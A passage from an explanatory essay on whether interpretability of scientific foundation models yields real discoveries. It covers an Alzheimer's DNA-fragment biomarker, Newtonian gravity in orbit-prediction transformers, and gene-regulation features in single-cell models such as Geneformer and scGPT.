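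The intervals show roughly which true scores are compatible with the data. For fragment length, these range from barely better than a coin toss to very good. The intervals for length and methylation overlap from 0.56 to 0.79, so methylation might be just as informative. A direct comparison could be more precise than this overlap suggests, because every test used the same 25 people, but Goodfire reports only the separate intervals.

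One person can change these scores a lot. Suppose 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's. There would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean the regression ranked about 122 of them correctly. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would put 13 more pairs in the wrong order and lower the AUROC by 0.08. That is more than the difference between 0.78 for length alone and 0.84 for all three kinds of information, so the data can't establish that the other two add anything.

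Goodfire takes the Parkinson's result as a sign that the classifier detects Alzheimer's specifically and not brain degeneration in general. But a classifier that had learned some peculiarity of the Alzheimer's samples would also fail on a different dataset. A better test would include Alzheimer's patients and Parkinson's patients from the same clinics.

Fragment length also changes in other conditions. Cui, Du and colleagues (2020), in *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, found altered lengths after strokes. Heuer (2024) found shorter fragments in two groups of people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Goodfire's 11 measures might still be specific to Alzheimer's, since they concern particular regions of the genome.

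### Would a plain analysis have found it?

Goodfire says nobody had systematically applied fragment analysis to Alzheimer's before, but researchers had already noticed the possibility. Liu and colleagues describe an exploratory 2020 study by Santamaria and colleagues in which Alzheimer's patients had significantly lower concentrations of fragments of about 166 and 500 base pairs than healthy older people. Stancheva, Toncheva and Karachanak-Yankova also named fragmentation patterns as a possible diagnostic sign in their August 2025 paper, *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research*.

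Comparing only median fragment lengths might have missed the signal. In *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease*, Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues (2025) found a median length of 167 base pairs in 35 patients and 165 in 35 healthy people, which was not a significant difference. An overall median could easily hide a change in the shortest fragments from a few regions.

A more detailed analysis doesn't need a foundation model. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* used inexpensive, low-coverage sequencing to study DNA fragments from 1,446 people. It reports detecting Alzheimer's from fragment patterns in a group of 645. The study is much larger than Goodfire's and supports the general idea, though it did not test the same 11 measures.

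However, *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis* (2026) still describes such methods as largely unexplored outside cancer. Goodfire's contribution is better described as drawing attention to a neglected signal and proposing specific measures of it than as discovering it.

Goodfire emphasises a more modest use of interpretability, which it calls "hypothesis triage". A laboratory can't investigate thousands of possible signals, so researchers look inside a model to decide which to test first. Examining Pleiades led the team to prioritise fragment length over methylation, which they would otherwise have favoured.

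Triage probably saved little work in this case. Goodfire ran the same selection procedure on length, methylation and cell types, using ordinary statistics on data it already had. Anyone who ran those three analyses would have seen that length performed best, without examining Pleiades's internals. Triage would be more useful where testing each candidate takes months of laboratory work. Researchers could test its value by comparing how often signals suggested by a model's internals hold up with how often experts' suggestions do.

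### Disease or sample handling

Goodfire concedes that its tools identify what drives a model's predictions but can't determine whether that reflects the biology of the disease or an artefact of data collection. Fragment length is especially vulnerable to artefacts. If blood stands too long in a common type of tube, white blood cells release more DNA into it. Freezing and thawing can also affect the fragments. Liu and colleagues cite a study of healthy people in which the share of short fragments rose 30 minutes after a meal and fell after two hours.

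Macías and colleagues had a related problem. About half of their samples were contaminated with longer DNA, and the amount of contamination correlated strongly with the methylation they measured, so they had to adjust their analysis for it.

Such effects matter if they differ between patients and healthy people. Patients might give blood at a memory clinic in the afternoon, while volunteers come to a research centre before breakfast. Ranking the regions within each person removes a shift that affects every region equally, but extra DNA from white blood cells would alter some regions more than others. The second cohort provides some protection, because an artefact would have to recur there in the same direction to improve the score.

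### Waiting for validation

The companies have an interest in the result. Goodfire sells interpretability services, and its *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* presents Prima Mente as a customer. It says experimental validation is under way and a publication will follow, but neither company appears to have published the results yet.

Independent comment is also scarce. An article in the biotechnology magazine GEN quotes only Prima Mente's co-founder. It reports that Pleiades is part of SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK, and that its success rate for detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's is 89 per cent, or 97 per cent when combined with protein measurements. These figures describe the whole model, so they don't show whether the 11 length measures work.

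A fragment test would also have to improve on the blood tests doctors already have. According to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026), the US regulator cleared the first blood test for Alzheimer's in May 2025 and had cleared four by September 2026. These tests measure proteins linked to the disease. Measuring fragment length could still be useful if it helps identify patients the protein tests miss, or helps explain how the disease damages cells.

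### Known biology inside Evo 2

Goodfire has also studied Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute that reads DNA from all domains of life, from bacteria to humans. Goodfire broke the model's activations into features and found some that correspond to biological sequence, structure and function. It also found that the activations for different species lie along a curved surface that reflects the tree of life, which shows how species are related by descent.

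Biologists already knew this tree, so finding it was evidence about Evo 2 rather than a discovery in biology. The finding is still useful because a model that has learned evolutionary relationships from raw DNA is more likely to have learned other real structure. Researchers can also use known biology to check their tools before they interpret an unfamiliar feature.

Work on genetic variants comes closer to providing new information. Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic used the internals of a genome model to predict which of the 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, a public database, cause disease. Goodfire reports leading accuracy on about 839,000 of them and lists the features behind each prediction. For a variant whose effect is unknown, a geneticist would get both a prediction and a possible explanation to investigate. Either could be wrong, and a correct prediction would not show that the explanation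 is right, since some models of orbits and of single cells predict well without representing the true mechanism.

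## Orbit and single-cell models that predict without the true mechanism

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether a model that predicts accurately has learned the law behind its data, because physicists already know the law. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This let him predict where a planet would be, but not explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to falling objects. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law.

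A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones, using 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets stay where they are.

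### Testing for Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues did not look for gravity in the network's activations. They fine-tuned the network on a small amount of new data and studied how it filled in the rest. If its predictions already rested on masses, positions and velocities, a few examples should be enough for it to learn another quantity that depends on them. The obvious choice was the force between the star and a planet:

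F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1 per cent of the positions in our own solar system, but it predicted the forces at the other positions poorly. A much simpler method, which received the true masses, positions and velocities and relied on the two most similar examples, predicted them well, so the examples contained enough information to do this.

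Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. In another, it was proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the simpler method's predictions.

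Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. But symbolic regression returns a formula even when the numbers are mostly noise, so the five formulas are better evidence that the predictions follow no simple law than that the network contains five strange laws.

A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have learned that mass from the orbits. To make the test fair, the researchers revealed two of the forces in each test system. Only the distance changes within a system, so even one known force would determine the contribution of the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and symbolic regression again gave a wrong law, with a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

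### Why an ellipse is enough

The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an ellipse. A network could therefore predict a planet's next position by fitting an ellipse to its earlier positions and continuing along it, without calculating a force.

Suppose a planet moves around a circle of radius 1, covering 10 degrees per time step, and has just gone from (1, 0) to (0.985, 0.174). Continuing the circle to 20 degrees puts it at (0.940, 0.342). Newton's method instead uses the last two positions and the acceleration:

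next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Without gravity, the planet would move in a straight line to (0.970, 0.347). The sun's pull shifts it by (−0.030, −0.005), which also puts it at (0.940, 0.342). The two methods give the same answer, so training on positions alone does not push the network toward Newton's.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated which method a transformer learns. They first found a flaw in the original design by Vafa's team, which had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random initial encoding. The network therefore started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, a linear probe on these encodings explained only 86 per cent of the variance in the coordinates. Such rough representations of position make it hard for a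 network to compute distances, which the law of gravity depends on.

Liu and colleagues therefore entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This caused small errors to build up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the earlier positions during training prevented this. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and trained linear probes to recover either the force or the dimensions of the ellipse.

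| Past positions available | Variance explained for force | Variance explained for the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9 per cent | About 90 per cent | Higher |
| 100 | About 90 per cent | 99.8 per cent | Lower |

The network that represented force more precisely made worse predictions. It calculated from only two positions, so it was sensitive to every error in them, while the Kepler-like network fitted a curve to 100 positions, which averaged out the noise. A developer who chose the most accurate network would therefore have chosen the Kepler-like one.

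Liu and colleagues call the restriction to recent positions a minimal assumption, but someone who didn't know the law would have had no reason to choose two positions, and the prediction errors would have been a reason not to. All of their simulated orbits had a star of the same mass. In Vafa's simulations the star's mass varied, so two positions would not have been enough to calculate the force. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, so their results don't show that the network uses the force.

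### A network with a place for the force

An earlier network did lead researchers to the law of gravity. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They built their network so that it had to calculate the acceleration of each body i as follows:

aᵢ = (1/mᵢ) × sum over all other bodies j of F(mᵢ, mⱼ, rᵢⱼ)

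F is a small neural network that takes two masses and the displacement rᵢⱼ between the bodies, and outputs a force. Dividing the total force on a body by its mass to get its acceleration is Newton's second law. The researchers also built in his third law by making the forces two bodies exert on each other equal and opposite. They fitted the masses during training, along with the network's weights, rather than supplying known values. They fixed the Sun's mass at 1 to set the scale.

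They then applied symbolic regression to F alone, using 500 examples and favouring simple formulas. The best formula was Newton's law of gravitation. When they re-estimated the masses with it, the results matched the known values almost perfectly. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

Much of the success came from the design. This network received only the bodies' displacements at a single moment, so it had no past orbit to continue. It also trained on accelerations rather than positions, and everything it learned about the interaction between two bodies had to go through F, so the researchers knew where to look for a force. They still had to find how the force depends on mass and distance.

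Lemos and colleagues accept that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions. But in a field with no equivalent of Newton's second and third laws, researchers would have to guess the framework before a network could fill in the missing part.

### Pathways without regulation

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained to predict part of a cell's gene activity from the rest, each using data from at least 30 million single cells. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. A model that had learned which factors control which genes could help biologists predict the effect of a drug.

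A model can predict gene activity well without learning which genes control which. Suppose gene A turns on both B and C. B and C are then active in the same cells, so the model can predict C from B. But silencing B has no effect on C. Biologists call the association between B and C co-expression, and in undisturbed cells it can look the same as one gene controlling another.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. The autoencoders produced 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. About 52 per cent of Geneformer's features and 31 per cent of scGPT's matched a process, pathway or other relationship recorded in biological databases. Geneformer's early layers had features for molecular machinery such as DNA repair, and its later layers had more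 features for broad processes such as cell differentiation.

Some of these features also affected the model's output. When Kendiukhov ablated each of 50 features in a later layer of Geneformer, the typical feature changed the predictions for its own genes 2.4 times as much as those for other genes. The same experiment on scGPT showed no such difference, possibly because Kendiukhov had to use placeholder values for gene activity.

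The test for regulation used cells in which an experiment had silenced a single gene. Geneformer's features responded to 92 of 100 silenced genes, so its activations reflected the silencing. But for only 3 of 48 transcription factors did the responding features match the factor's known targets. With autoencoders trained on more varied tissues, the number rose to 5. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer, not the autoencoders. The true number of matches could be higher, because the database of known targets is incomplete.

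### Tracing one feature's effects

In a companion study, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, followed the effects of features through the layers of both models. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a cell and record the activations at every layer.
2. Set one feature to zero and subtract only that feature's contribution from the activations. This leaves alone whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.
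3. Run the remaining layers, and use their autoencoders to find which later features have changed.
4. Repeat this for 200 cells. Keep a link between two features if the average change is more than half a standard deviation and goes in the same direction in over 70 per cent of cells.

This gave 96,892 links across four combinations of model, autoencoder and cell type. Many made biological sense. For example, ablating a feature for DNA damage in Geneformer weakened later features for the transition to cell division, which is consistent with real cells, which stop dividing when their DNA is damaged. The two models also shared 1,142 links between pairs of biological processes, more than ten times as many as expected by chance.

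These links are causal within the models. To test whether they match causal links in cells, Kendiukhov converted them into predictions about individual genes and compared 282,250 gene pairs with the results of gene-silencing experiments. The predicted direction of the effect was right 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predicted size was almost unrelated to the measured size, with a correlation of 0.038. For 36 of 599 silenced genes, the predicted targets were unusually common among the genes that responded, but about 30 such results would be expected by chance.

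The models might contain some information about regulation that the conversion blurred. Each feature stands for a group of genes that tend to be active together, and Kendiukhov paired the top ten genes of one feature with the top ten of another. But such models also did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of disturbing genes, according to a study cited in *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026).

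### A useful map of blood cells

Kendiukhov also had a more positive result in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026), which extracted a compact map of how blood cells develop from stem cells into types such as T cells and monocytes. The method applies weights copied from scGPT's attention heads to a cell's gene activity, and a small added layer then reduces the result to ten numbers. Training adjusts this layer so that the distance between two cell types matches the number of developmental steps between them on a reference chart.

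Kendiukhov compared the map with a three-layer classifier that used scGPT's ordinary activations. The map did significantly better on 6 of 8 classification measures, with about a thousandth as many trainable weights. It also put cells in developmental order better than any other method tested. Its correlation with the known order was 0.44, ignoring whether the order ran forwards or backwards, compared with 0.33 for the best existing method.

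A classifier using raw gene activity identified a cell's stage slightly more accurately, scoring 0.567 against 0.552 when each stage counts equally. An attempt to fit the same kind of map to a small set of lung data failed.

The map can be good even if scGPT has learned little about gene regulation. Cells at neighbouring stages have similar gene activity, so co-expression is enough to place them near each other, but it doesn't establish what would cause a cell to move from one stage to the next. Because training used the known chart, the map is a useful tool made from scGPT's weights, not a discovery about the order in which blood cells develop.

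### Explaining the model or the world

Posner and colleagues use the orbit and single-cell studies to argue that interpretability explains models and not the world. Even if researchers describe a model's mechanism perfectly, a different mechanism could have produced the data. Better interpretability tools can correct a wrong description of the model, but they can't fix a mismatch between the model's mechanism and the real one. The Alzheimer's signal has the same weakness, since it could come from sample handling.

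Posner and colleagues go further and argue that the main obstacle is that models often never learn the real mechanism, so nobody can extract it afterwards. Vafa's network fits this argument, but other cases are more encouraging. Liu's experiments suggest that an ordinary transformer can represent forces under the right conditions, and Posner and colleagues themselves mention protein models with features for known binding sites, the places where a protein attaches to other molecules.

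One response is to treat any mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the world. Hu and colleagues recommend testing it with new data, experiments or measurements that are independent of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model. The comparison with gene-silencing experiments was such a test, and its results mostly did not support the hypothesis that the links reflect regulation.

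This approach works with any existing model, but it doesn't improve the hypotheses. Kendiukhov's tracing produced 29,864 links between processes that the reference databases do not connect. A laboratory could not test them all, and it has little reason to start testing them because the results for individual genes were near chance.

### Training models towards real mechanisms

Posner and colleagues would rather change how models learn. A world model predicts how an environment will change. In their proposed mechanistic world model, training would divide this prediction among three components: variables that describe a system, mechanisms that act on those variables, and a structure that specifies which mechanisms act on which variables. Training would minimise a total of the following form:

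total = complexity of the variables and mechanisms + penalty for not reusing mechanisms + prediction errors across all systems

Suppose such a model learned about planets and falling stones together. A rule for continuing ellipses would work for the planets, but the model would need another rule for the stones. The law of gravity covers both, so it might predict equally well with a smaller penalty. If the model learned only about planets, the penalty for not reusing mechanisms would do little to favour the law of gravity.

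No existing system does all of this. Some programs learn small libraries of reusable mechanisms, but mostly in simple simulated or game-like settings. Posner and colleagues concede that larger predictive models might eventually learn real mechanisms without any special design. They add that infinitely many representations can fit the same observations, so the result depends on the designers' built-in preferences. The simplest mechanism that fits the data can be wrong, so even with a sensible preference for simplicity, the independent tests that Hu and colleagues recommend would still be necessary.

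For single-cell models, Kendiukhov suggests the more limited change of including in the original training data experiments that disturb genes. In the example of genes A, B and C, C would still be active in cells with B silenced. A model that predicted C from B would make errors, and training would push it towards predicting C from A.

### Predicting where a model will fail

Finding the mechanism a model uses can be worthwhile even when that mechanism is wrong about the world, because it helps people predict the model's mistakes. A network that continues ellipses should fail when a comet passes close to Jupiter, because Jupiter's gravity bends the comet's path. A model that relies on co-expression should be unreliable at predicting what happens when a drug blocks a gene.

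Vafa and colleagues provide some evidence for this from the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and the networks' top choice for the next move was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. But when they fine-tuned one of the networks to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had the wrong pieces but the right set of legal moves. The network seemed to encode just enough of the board to determine which moves were legal.

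This suggests that such networks will have trouble with questions that the legal moves do not settle, such as which player has more pieces. Networks that relied more on the true board learned to answer such questions better, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 depending on the question, though these came from only a few networks. Even with an incomplete mechanism, training on the game helped a great deal. A transformer trained on the game could then learn to predict which player had more pieces with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from random weights.
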